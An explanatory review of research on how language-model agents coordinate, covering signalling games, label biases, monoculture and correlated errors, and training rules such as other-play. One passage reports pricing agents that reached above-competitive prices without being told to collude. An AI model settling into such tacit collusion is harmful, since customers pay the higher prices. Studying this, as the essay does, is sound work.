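In the card game Tiny Hanabi, players can take a safe 8 or signal for a possible 10. In the symmetric version, programs written by different language models did well because they could pair the letters and the numbers in order. Training methods that ignore labels cannot choose between the two possible pairings, so they take the safe 8.

If a misread signal earns nothing, signalling beats the safe 8 only when the players read it the same way more than 80 per cent of the time. The programs easily exceeded that rate. GPT-5.2 wrote a program for this game that depended less on the players agreeing. Its first player always chose the safe B and so took no risk, while its second player was ready to read A as 1 and C as 2, so it could still benefit if its partner signalled.

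The original Tiny Hanabi has only one best code. If the first player uses C to signal a 2 and the partner holds a 1, the players score nothing whatever the partner does, so A has to mean 2 and C has to mean 1. A method that ignores labels can work this out from the payoffs, but the familiar order of letters and numbers suggests the opposite code to a language model.

| How the players were paired | Original game, one best code | Symmetric game, two equally good codes |
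|---|---|---|
| Both halves of one program | 9.48 | 9.87 |
| Two programs by the same model | 7.40 | 9.53 |
| Programs by different models | 6.48 | 9.53 |

Programs written by different models did worse in the game with a unique solution than in the symmetric version. About 31 per cent of their games failed completely, compared with 3 per cent, and their average payoff of 6.48 was below the 8 guaranteed by the safe option.

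The reasoning of two models shows how this happened. GPT-5.2 worked out from the payoffs that A had to mean 2. Claude Opus 4.5 used A for 1 and the safe B for 2. It called this code "natural", and the code would average 9 points with a partner who also used it. If Claude's first player holds a 1 and plays A, GPT-5.2's second player assumes the card is a 2 and replies wrongly. Claude could not rely on its own code either, since two programs it wrote separately averaged only 2.64 points together.

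The symmetric game has an equilibrium selection problem, which the models' shared habit solved. The same habit brought the problem back in the original game, where the payoffs were already enough to select an equilibrium.

### Labels that carry meaning

Alphabetical order doesn't depend on what the options are, but in the Hint–Guess game, which Hayler and colleagues took from earlier work, players can use what the labels mean. Each of two players has a hand of cards, each marked with a number and a letter. One card in the guesser's hand is the target, but only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one card from their own hand, and both players win if the guesser then picks the target.

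The simplest hint is an identical card. If the hinter has none, a card with the same number or letter may work. In the hardest cases, the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the guesser has to reason that a partner who meant another card would have shown one more like it. Four models that chose one action at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, always gave the hint that people would give in three of the four types of situation, and did so 94 per cent of the time in the hardest. In the wider game, language models did about as well as people, who averaged 0.75 points.

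Programs did badly at the same game because they again relied on ordering. GPT-5.4 wrote one that sorted both hands and used a card's position in one hand to indicate a position in the other. When the same program plays both roles, this identifies every target as long as the hinter has at least as many different cards as the guesser. But a partner is unlikely to invent the same scheme.

Models that chose one action at a time occasionally did this too. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the card 1C to indicate the target 1C, which works only if the partner expects a literal signal. Grok 4.1 Fast held a 1C, but it sorted both hands, found that 1C came second in Claude's, and guessed the second card in its own, 2A.

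### A slightly better lever and a red arrow

In the original Tiny Hanabi, a familiar order conflicted with a large difference in payoff. Hayler and colleagues also built a game in which the payoffs differ only slightly. Two players each pull a lever and earn points only if they pull the same one. One lever pays 1.01, and another has a big red arrow on it but pays slightly less.

If the lever with the arrow pays 1, the better lever is worth pulling as long as the partner pulls it with a probability of at least 1/2.01, or about 49.8 per cent. The extra hundredth of a point therefore adds little incentive, but it matters because both players can see that it makes one lever uniquely best. The two standard criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, also favour this lever.

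Only Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs that reliably followed the payoffs in all the games of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and the other models alternated between the arrow and the better lever. If half of all programs chose each lever, a random pair would match half the time and average about 0.5 points, although agreeing on either lever would have given them at least 1.

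In a second game, the same conflict is about codes. Alice learns which of four columns is active and chooses a row. Bob sees her row and chooses a column, and they earn the payoff in that cell only if he chose the active column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Row B | 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Row D | 0 | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |

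The players can pair A with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4 and always earn 1. Or they can follow the higher payoffs, pairing B with 1, D with 2, A with 3 and C with 4, and always earn 1.01. The two codes disagree on every letter, so if Alice follows the payoffs and Bob follows the alphabet, they will earn nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 used the alphabetical code in three of its six runs, so it could not rely on its own programs matching each other.

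The labels in these games are unambiguous, and every player can work out the payoffs. Players fail to coordinate because they don't know whether their partner puts payoffs or labels first.

Small payoff differences also disturb coordination among people. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that people often coordinated on a conspicuous label when both options paid both players the same, but did much less well when the payoffs differed even slightly between the players. In these unequal games, one player gained a little more from one option and the partner a little more from the other, so the players had reasons to choose differently. The language models failed in the lever game even though their interests were identical, since both players prefer the 1.01 lever.

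### The pull of the letter A

Experimenters often call the options A and B to avoid suggesting an answer, but these letters are not neutral for a language model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play repeated two-action games against an opponent who mixed the actions in fixed proportions. They trained a linear readout to estimate these proportions from the models' internal activity. They could then calculate which action had the highest expected payoff if the estimate was right, and compare it with the action the model chose.

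When the best action was labelled A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game. Sobotka and colleagues rearranged the labels to check whether the models were favouring the first option listed, but the extra probability still went to the option labelled A. Including the estimate of the opponent's behaviour in the prompt reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

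Choosing A too often is a mistake against an opponent who plays fixed proportions, but in a matching game it could be a useful shared default. Two copies that each chose A with probability 0.9 would match 82 per cent of the time. If two companies' software labelled the options in opposite ways, however, they would match only 18 per cent of the time. The models might also prefer A when B has the higher payoff, and two players who both did this would coordinate on the worse equilibrium.

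An attraction to one letter can also make experiments harder to interpret. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round games with and without sending each other a non-binding message before each choice. Messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and players earned more. In all four games, both players choosing A paid more than both choosing B, so the totals alone cannot show whether the messages helped players find the better outcome or strengthened an existing pull towards the letter.

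In their version of the stag hunt, both players get 5 if they both choose A and 1 if they both choose B, while a player who chooses A alone gets 0 and the partner gets 3. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour A, so a player who reasoned well would make the same choice as one who merely liked the letter. Without messages, Gemma 2 9B chose A in 91 per cent of cases in this game. It also chose A in 72 per cent of cases in the prisoner's dilemma, where B gives a player more in any single round whatever the partner does, so those choices could reflect cooperation or a habit of choosing A.

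However, a preference for one letter cannot explain all of the choices. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B players switched between A and B in every round, whereas players who simply preferred one label would have repeated it, as Lorè and colleagues point out. Playing the same games with the letters swapped would show how much of the rise in A choices came from the outcome attached to A and how much from the letter itself.

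### Who chooses the wording

Whether labels solve the equilibrium selection problem depends partly on how the two partners came to read the words they did.

When two agents read the same page, a label can help them coordinate as much as a real difference between the options. This is why the programs in symmetric Tiny Hanabi agreed. The agents still have to use the label in the same way, which Grok and Gemini failed to do when one followed the order of the list and the other followed the alphabet. Shared wording makes the selection problem easier because whoever wrote the page made some of the arbitrary choices for both agents.

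**The wording differs by accident.** The agents may read different descriptions without anyone having planned it and without either agent knowing. A model's choices can also change because of text that has nothing to do with the game. Lorè and colleagues recalculated the probabilities of their models' choices after adding four unrelated sentences, such as "Grass is green." Qwen 2.5 7B became about 7 percentage points less likely to switch actions between rounds when the prompt presented the sentences as unrelated text, and about 8 points more likely when it presented them as a message from the partner.

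The setting of the game also mattered. The researchers described each game in six ways, including as a business, social or team interaction. Messages usually made players more consistent, but they made players less consistent in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, all of them with social or team settings. An agent that cannot check what its partner is reading has good reason to prefer cues that stay the same when the text is translated or the options are reordered, such as numbers or the payoffs themselves. If misreading a signal lowers the payoff as much as it does in Cat and Dog, the agent should take the safe option unless it is fairly sure that its partner sees the same wording.

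**One party controls the wording.** A website that describes the options to both agents could help them coordinate by marking one, but it could also mark the option that suits its owner. Claude Opus 4.5's programs followed the red arrow every time, so a marketplace could probably have steered two of them to a lever that paid them slightly less. The programs would still have coordinated, but on an equilibrium the owner selected.

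Companies' instructions to their own agents can also affect people who never see them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless phrases in their prompts substantially changed how high the prices went. When firms compete repeatedly, many price levels can be stable, so a phrase can help select one. A firm could find a profitable phrase by trial and error, without contacting its competitors, and its customers would pay the higher price.

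## When choosing alike is the failure

Even when two agents see the same wording and share a default, agreeing can leave them worse off. Some games reward players for choosing differently. Similar agents also tend to make the same mistakes when they judge facts or people. And agents that reliably agree may settle on an option that gives all of them a lower payoff than another would.

### Games that reward different choices

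In a coordinated divergence game, players earn a reward if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Two families choosing among equally good beaches are playing such a game if each wants a beach to itself. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1) equilibria in which neither player randomises, because the first player can take any option and the second can take any of the others. Five beaches give 20 such equilibria, compared with 5 if the families wanted to meet.

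Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who chooses each option with probability 1/*n* will choose differently from any partner with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, and that no strategy guarantees a higher probability. This probability is 0.5 with two options, 0.8 with five and 0.99 with 100. With more than two options, players who ignore labels are therefore more likely to differ than to match.

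Two copies of a language model can do much worse. If each copy chooses option *i* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, they choose differently with probability 1 − Σ*p*<sub>*i*</sub>². Two copies of the hypothetical model that picks heads with probability 0.95 would therefore win a divergence game only 9.5 per cent of the time. If a model always gives the same answer to the same message, two copies that receive the same message always lose.

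In a matching game, the instruction "take heads" is enough for both players. When one player has to take heads and the other tails, a rule also has to distinguish the players, for instance by giving heads to the one whose company comes first in the alphabet. Two copies with identical prompts have nothing to distinguish them. Two different models may choose differently without any rule. If they have to pick different numbers, and one always answers 7 and the other always answers 1, they win every time without taking each other into account.

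### Models told to differ

The third arm of Ballestero and colleagues' experiment with 12 open questions was a divergence game. Two people still gave the same answer about 4 per cent of the time, two different models 9 per cent, and two copies of one model 27 per cent. The lowest achievable rate for players who randomise is slightly above zero, since two players who each pick a month at random with equal probability still match one time in 12.

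| Two copies of | Agreement when the reward is for differing |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% |
| o4-mini | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11% |

The instruction had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, whose copies agreed 92 per cent of the time when told to match. Models that reason before answering did better on average, but even copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer about three times as often as two people did.

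In their written reasoning, the models usually recommended choosing something obscure, which is a sensible strategy. This kind of strategic reasoning was 68 percentage points more common than in the picking arm, but agreement was only 31 points lower. One likely explanation is that the models also have a most likely obscure answer. Two copies that both reject Paris as too obvious may both choose Ouagadougou.

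Ballestero and colleagues checked whether the models knew too few answers or could not randomise. They had each model list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then choose one at random. Two copies of the same model then matched 12 per cent of the time, and two different models 4 per cent, about as rarely as people. The models could therefore have done much better in the divergence arm than they did.

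When one copy used a random list and the other had the ordinary divergence prompt, they matched only 4 per cent of the time. Part of this improvement came from giving the two copies different instructions, which can prevent coordination in a matching game but helped here because the copies had to choose differently.

Raising the temperature also makes a model less predictable, but it makes matching less likely. A pair's expected score for differing is 1 minus its agreement rate. If a player's choice probabilities are the same whatever the goal, the scores for matching and differing add up to 1, so any setting that improves one worsens the other. In the ten models tested, the highest temperature lowered agreement in all three arms, but not significantly. Even at the highest and lowest settings, models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing.

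Doing well at both tasks requires responding to the goal, and models did so more strongly than people. Agreement fell between the matching arm and the divergence arm by 45 percentage points for copies of the same model, 44 for different models and 27 for people. People are better at avoiding each other largely because their answers vary more to begin with.

Even when models were given personas based on the human subjects, copies still differed much less reliably than people, and pairs of different models did not improve at all. Telling models that they faced an identical copy reduced agreement in the divergence arm by only 2 points on average, which was not statistically significant. But models without a separate reasoning stage did improve significantly. Learning that the partner was a copy helped them because it meant that their own first answer was the one to avoid.

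### Crossing a bridge one at a time

Many practical tasks require partners to take different roles. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars that both yield get stuck.

In their Brittle Bridge game, two players start on the same side of a bridge and must both cross it. They move at the same time and lose 1 point each turn until both are across. If both stay on the bridge for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. The count restarts whenever either player steps off. So one player can walk straight across while the other keeps stepping onto the first tile and back off, then follows. Either player can lead, but they have to settle on one.

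Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast that chose one move at a time averaged about −150 points over 50 games, and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged −13. Hayler and colleagues count a score of −20 or lower as a failure, which happened in 14 per cent of Grok's games and 10 per cent of GPT-5.2's. The two models seem to have failed in different ways. Seven bridge collapses would lower the average by 140 points, which accounts for nearly all of Grok's losses. A single collapse would have taken GPT-5.2's average below −20, so its failed pairs must have crossed slowly without breaking the bridge.

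Programs that specify both roles in advance can name a leader. Those written by Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −9 both when one program played both roles and when they were paired with one another, but −173 when paired with programs by other models. Gemini 3 Pro's programs showed the same pattern, averaging −10, −10 and −121. Two users of the same product would therefore cross safely, but users of different products would sometimes break the bridge. DeepSeek V3.2's programs averaged −598 even when one program played both roles, so their problem was more basic than choosing a leader.

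The Narrow Tunnel game is modelled on the Waymo incident. Two players at opposite ends have to swap places, but the middle has room for only one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored −5 when the same program played both sides, but averaged −68.3 when paired with one another. That average covers three pairs and fits one pair scoring −5 and two scoring −100, presumably because the players in those two never got past each other.

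Copies of models that chose one move at a time almost always succeeded in the tunnel. In 50 games, Grok 4.1 Fast never failed and GPT-5.2 failed once. A blocked move in the tunnel only uses up a turn, so players can try again until one advances and the other waits, but on the bridge they may not get a second attempt.

### One screening program for every employer

When a choice can be right or wrong, agents that think alike tend to be wrong about the same cases. In a monoculture, many decision makers use the same or similar models and so tend to decide alike. The modern argument against monoculture comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. As Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) summarise it in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is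 better than any alternative available to each of them, because their errors become correlated.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, two of whom are qualified, and a coin toss decides which firm goes first. Each firm takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm's staff judge independently of the other's and rank the unqualified applicant first 15 per cent of the time, second 45 per cent and last 40 per cent. An algorithm never ranks this applicant first and ranks them second or last equally often, so it is more accurate. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the unqualified applicant.

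| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 23.4% | 26.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 10.6% | 25.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 25 per cent chance of a bad hire, compared with 23.4 per cent if both had relied on their staff. The algorithm is much better at first choices than at second choices, and when both firms use it, the firm that goes second always gets the algorithm's second choice. Staff at the second firm would have judged the remaining applicants afresh.

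For applicants, the danger is that every firm wrongly rejects the same person. If three models each make this mistake with probability 0.1 and their errors are independent, all three make it only once in a thousand cases, compared with one in ten if the firms use the same model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several accurate models trained on one dataset can come close to independence. That depends on the source of the error. If it results from chance steps in training, such as the random starting point, a developer can train again on the same data and may get a model that judges the person correctly. But if the data contain nobody like that person, every model can make the same mistake, and developers need more data to fix it. Companies that train on overlapping text face both kinds of error.

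### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. Accurate models often agree just because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

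| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. After allowing for these factors, pairs of more accurate models were still more likely to share errors. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

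Random guessing is a low baseline, however. Test writers include plausible wrong answers, which would attract even models that had nothing in common. Some of the questions that two strong models both miss may also have a wrong answer key. The overlap is large, but the study can't show how much of it comes from shared training.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 per cent, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and the other 75 per cent would get none, however many firms there were.

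Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so models that agreed to reject them were not necessarily wrong. Monoculture may even benefit applicants on average. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's (2024) argument that firms would hire about as many people in total, and that those with offers would have more choice about where to work.

### Ten copies, 1.4 forecasters

A group of forecasters can be more accurate than its members because independent errors partly cancel out. Copies of one model lose most of this benefit. Suppose there are *N* forecasters whose errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average error is σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*. For *M* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number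 of independent forecasters:

*M* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.68, *M* is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. As the group grows, *M* approaches 1/*r*, which is about 1.47, so a thousand copies would still be worth less than 1.5 independent forecasters.

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which measured the errors of copies from four families of small models. The study also ran a prediction market, in which traders buy shares in possible answers and the prices reflect which answers they think likely. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on questions with two possible answers, taken from a test about common misconceptions. The market favoured the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2 per cent of the time. The market's accuracy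 stayed between 66 and 70 per cent with anywhere from 5 to 40 copies. The difference from a single copy is within the margin of error, so the market did not clearly reduce accuracy, but it did not improve it either.

The formula describes a simple average, whereas this market gave more influence to traders who had earned more money, so *M* is only a rough guide. Errors may also look more alike on questions about misconceptions than they would on other subjects, and two traders who are both wrong on a two-answer question must have given the same answer.

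Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to tuning. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after the step that trains a model to produce answers people or other models prefer. This step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Pretraining may therefore leave a model with several likely answers, and tuning may then concentrate its choices on one default. But the comparison covers copies of the same model, so it doesn't show that tuning makes different companies' models more alike.

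They tried several remedies:

- At a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.3, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from about 71 to 62 per cent.
- Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.
- The correlation between different model families was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2.

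If every pair had a correlation of 0.40, even a very large group of models from different families would be equivalent to at most 1/0.40, or 2.5, independent forecasters.

### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

Prices can rise when everybody wants the same thing. Ezaki and colleagues simulated 30 days of a freight market in which 50 language-model agents, each acting for a shipper, booked transport with 20 carriers. Every day, each agent ranked three carriers for its load. The first one with enough room took it, and if none did, the load went unserved. Carriers that turned away freight raised their prices the next day.

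On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run, and the top three together averaged 79 per cent. Agents based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite when they faced the same set of carriers. In the run described in detail, the favourite was a reasonable choice for each shipper because it was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, but it could not carry everyone's freight.

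The top three's share later settled at about 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for random choices. In the same detailed run, the favourite's price reached its upper limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 per cent. The loads it turned away went to other carriers, including newcomers with no ratings, which could then build up a record. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices rise more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up with a similar share, so the capacity limits caused most of its decline. Over the adjustment, average prices rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and shippers' surplus, the value of transport minus its price and the cost of delays, halved.

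Splitting the shippers among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect, as one would expect if the models favour the same carrier. The top three carriers' final share was 41 per cent, compared with 46 per cent with OpenAI's model alone, but there were only five mixed runs. But the share did differ between models used alone. When agents could see all 20 carriers, it was 43 per cent with OpenAI's model and 51 per cent with Google's. With Anthropic's, it stayed between 25 and 31 per cent however many carriers the agents saw.

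Showing how much room each carrier had left worked much better. The top three's share fell to 29 per cent, and shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The displayed figures changed during the day, so agents that booked at different times saw different information and had good reason to choose differently. An important limitation of the simulation is that a carrier's reliability affected its ratings but not whether it delivered.

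Most of the evidence on monoculture comes from such simulations and from tests, but some comes from real decisions. Ezaki and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bommasani and others, who found that independently deployed models gave the same individuals the same outcomes. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails* (2026), in which Cao, Wang and Yang present field evidence that access to generative AI led to monoculture in cryptocurrency markets.

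### Agreeing on the worse option

Players who share a default can also coordinate on an inferior equilibrium. Suppose matching on A gives each player a payoff of 1 and matching on B gives each 1.2, but a model chooses A out of habit with probability 0.95. Two copies earn about 0.91 each on average, although they could earn 1.2 by both choosing B. A copy that switched to B alone would earn only 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 on average. Choosing B is worthwhile only if the partner chooses it more than about 45 per cent of the time, so a stronger shared habit gives each player less reason to abandon it.

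Claude Opus 4.5's programs lost a little in this way when they chose the lever with the red arrow instead of the one with a payoff of 1.01. An equilibrium can also benefit the players but harm everyone else, as when pricing agents settle on high prices.

Language models can sometimes avoid an inferior equilibrium where other programs get stuck. Hayler and colleagues tested them on a game in which Bob controls a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice, standing above, can see which it is but can't tell him. If she jumps and he releases the trampoline, both earn a small reward. If Alice never jumps, Bob has no reason to pull the lever, and if he never pulls it, she has no reason to jump, so doing nothing is an equilibrium. Players trained with two standard algorithms usually end up doing nothing, because each learns by trial and error while the other does nothing.

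However, a sensible Alice would jump only if she saw a trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that it is safe to pull the lever. Several language models wrote programs that found this solution. The models could work out from the rules what would happen if both players changed their behaviour at once, which makes a bad equilibrium easier to escape.

### What mixing models gains and costs

Gorecki and Hardt pose the larger question in the title of a 2025 paper, *Monoculture or Multiplicity: Which is It?* Multiplicity means that many equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which would give someone rejected by one firm a real chance at the next. Cohen and colleagues note that multiplicity makes diversity possible, but that ordinary training often fails to produce that diversity. The studies by Kim and by Begin suggest that different models share far more errors than independent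 models would, but fewer than copies of one model would.

Mixing models therefore reduces shared errors, but it also reduces matching. The table shows how often each kind of pair succeeds, using the results of Ballestero and colleagues.

| Pair | When the reward is for matching | When the reward is for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 72% | 73% |
| Two different models | 53% | 91% |
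| Two people | 31% | 96% |

If a share *f* of a pair's games reward matching and the rest reward differing, copies succeed with probability 0.72*f* + 0.73(1 − *f*) and different models with probability 0.53*f* + 0.91(1 − *f*). These are equal when *f* is about 0.49, so if all games are equally important, copies do better only when about half or more of the games reward matching.

Competing firms have a reason to avoid one another's language models. Kim and colleagues describe a model by Raghavan (2024) in which competitors gain by being both accurate and different, and a firm may do better with a language model its rivals don't use than with the most accurate one. Choosing a language model then becomes a divergence game. If every firm switches from the most popular language model to the second most popular, they will all be using the same one again.

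An organisation that runs all the agents can give them different models or roles. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, among six ways such systems can fail. Agents from separate companies have nobody to assign their roles. They can use a difference that both can see, such as which arrived first, but only if they interpret it the same way. If one agent lets the first arrival cross the bridge and the other lets the last, both will cross or both will wait.

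## Agreeing on a rule or forming a convention

If two agents will meet at a bridge, their developers could agree on a rule for who crosses first before releasing them. The agents could also settle it themselves if they met often enough to learn from their successes and failures. Either method might work for agents whose models have different defaults, but the agents would need to share a rule or a history of meetings instead.

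### Other-play

In zero-shot coordination, developers can agree on a general learning rule but not on strategies. Hu and colleagues propose other-play as that rule. It trains an agent to do well with a partner who may have swapped any options that are interchangeable under the game's rules.

These swaps are the game's symmetries. For example, a robot that has to reach the centre of a square room has exactly the same task if someone swaps left and right both on its map and in its commands.

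Ordinary self-play searches for the two strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play searches for the strategies with the highest average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a randomly drawn symmetry of the game and φ(π₂) is the second player's strategy relabelled by φ. In practice, the training program gives each player a randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. A private code that depends on particular labels then fails most of the time, so the agents do not learn it.

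In the lever game, other-play leads agents to choose the lever that pays 0.9, the only one that isn't interchangeable with another. Agents from separate training runs all pulled it and earned as much with one another as they had in training.

Hu and colleagues argue that a company has no reason to abandon other-play if its partners use it, and that no other stable pair of learning rules earns more. A player also doesn't need much confidence that others have adopted it. Suppose a share *x* of partners use other-play and the rest pull one of the nine full-point levers at random. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9*x* on average, and pulling a full-point lever earns (1 − *x*)/9. The 0.9 lever is the better choice when *x* exceeds about 11 per cent.

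### Repeating or switching

Other-play fails when two different strategies are equally good by its own standard. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

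Without labels, both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both pulling the same lever or both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they can only choose at random again. When both players use the same strategy, either one earns an expected total of 0.5 over the two rounds, because the first round is worth 0 on average and the players match in it half the time. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a loss in the second, and the expected total is −0.5.

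Other-play cannot choose between repeating and switching because a relabelling applies to the whole game, so "the lever we both pulled" and "the lever neither of us pulled" keep their meaning however the levers are renamed. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with other-play, separate runs learned the two strategies about equally often, and agents that had learned different strategies failed when paired. They suspect that the same flaw explains some of other-play's results in Hanabi, where the agents in the original study scored about 8 points less with independently trained partners than with their own.

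### A tie-breaker made of random numbers

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaking function, which ranks strategies that score equally under other-play and always puts the same one first. In the two-round game, such a function could put first the strategy in which the players' actions are more closely correlated, which is repeating.

Treutlein and colleagues also built a function for choosing among strategies that works for any game. It uses a neural network with random, untrained weights to turn each possible record of play into a number, after processing the records so that the result does not depend on labels. Each developer trains several strategies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest average number. With up to 32 strategies to choose from, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible score. Treutlein and colleagues also proved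 that this version of other-play is optimal when developers can share a learning algorithm but no labels, and that no developer gains by being the only one to abandon it.

However, all the developers have to use the same random network. Another set of weights may rank switching first, and a developer who uses it will train an agent that fails with the others. Because the weights are random, using the same network means agreeing on an arbitrary choice, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues solve their problem as stated, but conclude that it does not reflect the aim of the research.

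A second game shows that the best-scoring strategy can be unsatisfactory. Players again try to match in the first two rounds, but in a third round the first player has a small extra task unrelated to matching, which makes the two players distinguishable. If they fail to match in the first round, they can use a rule such as "the first player switches and the second stays", which guarantees a match in the second round. The opposite rule works equally well. Treutlein and colleagues think it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random after a failure. Other-play never learns to do this, because choosing at random earns an average of 0.5 in the second round, while assigned roles earn 1.

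They propose that developers should be free to agree on high-level ideas for training but not on random seeds, parameters or code. "Repeat what worked" would then probably be acceptable because it is simple, while a particular table of random weights would not. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they do not define it formally.

### The regress

Players need a rule to choose between equally good equilibria. Several rules would work, including alphabetical order, the order of a list, and other-play with any of many tie-breakers, but two players who follow different rules may fail to coordinate. Choosing a rule is therefore another coordination game with several equilibria, and choosing a rule for choosing rules would be a third game. A shared model has the same problem, since two users can rely on its defaults only if both have chosen that model.

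The regress stops at a level where everyone can see why one option is better than the others, or where people can talk. Two cars at a narrow passage may be unable to negotiate, but engineers from their manufacturers can. Treutlein and colleagues note that a central authority could recommend a tie-breaker to everyone. That would move the selection problem to a place where it is easy to solve, and one decision could settle many games. But the agreement would come from the authority, not from a model's prior.

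### A written rule for language models

Developers of language-model agents can put such a rule directly into the prompt. Hayler and colleagues call these instructions coordination-friendly definitions. Their hand-written version, which mentions no particular game, instructs a model to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It has the model check whether a different but equivalent signalling code could replace the one it is considering, and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

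Hayler and colleagues gave it to both partners and compared the scores. In the table, "copies" are two instances of one model that choose one move at a time.

| Game | Players | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Different models, one move at a time | 2.9 | 5 |
| Cat and Dog | Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten-round signalling game | Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50 |
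| Ten-round signalling game | Copies of GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50 |
| Ten-round signalling game | Programs by different models | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Brittle Bridge | Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 |
| Brittle Bridge | Programs by different models | −146.9 | −93.4 |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | Programs by different models | 9.53 | 7.10 |

With the rule, all sixteen pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog, because Alice always removed the wall. Extra reasoning also stopped hurting smaller models. GPT-5 mini's score at its highest reasoning setting rose from 0.86 to 4.92.

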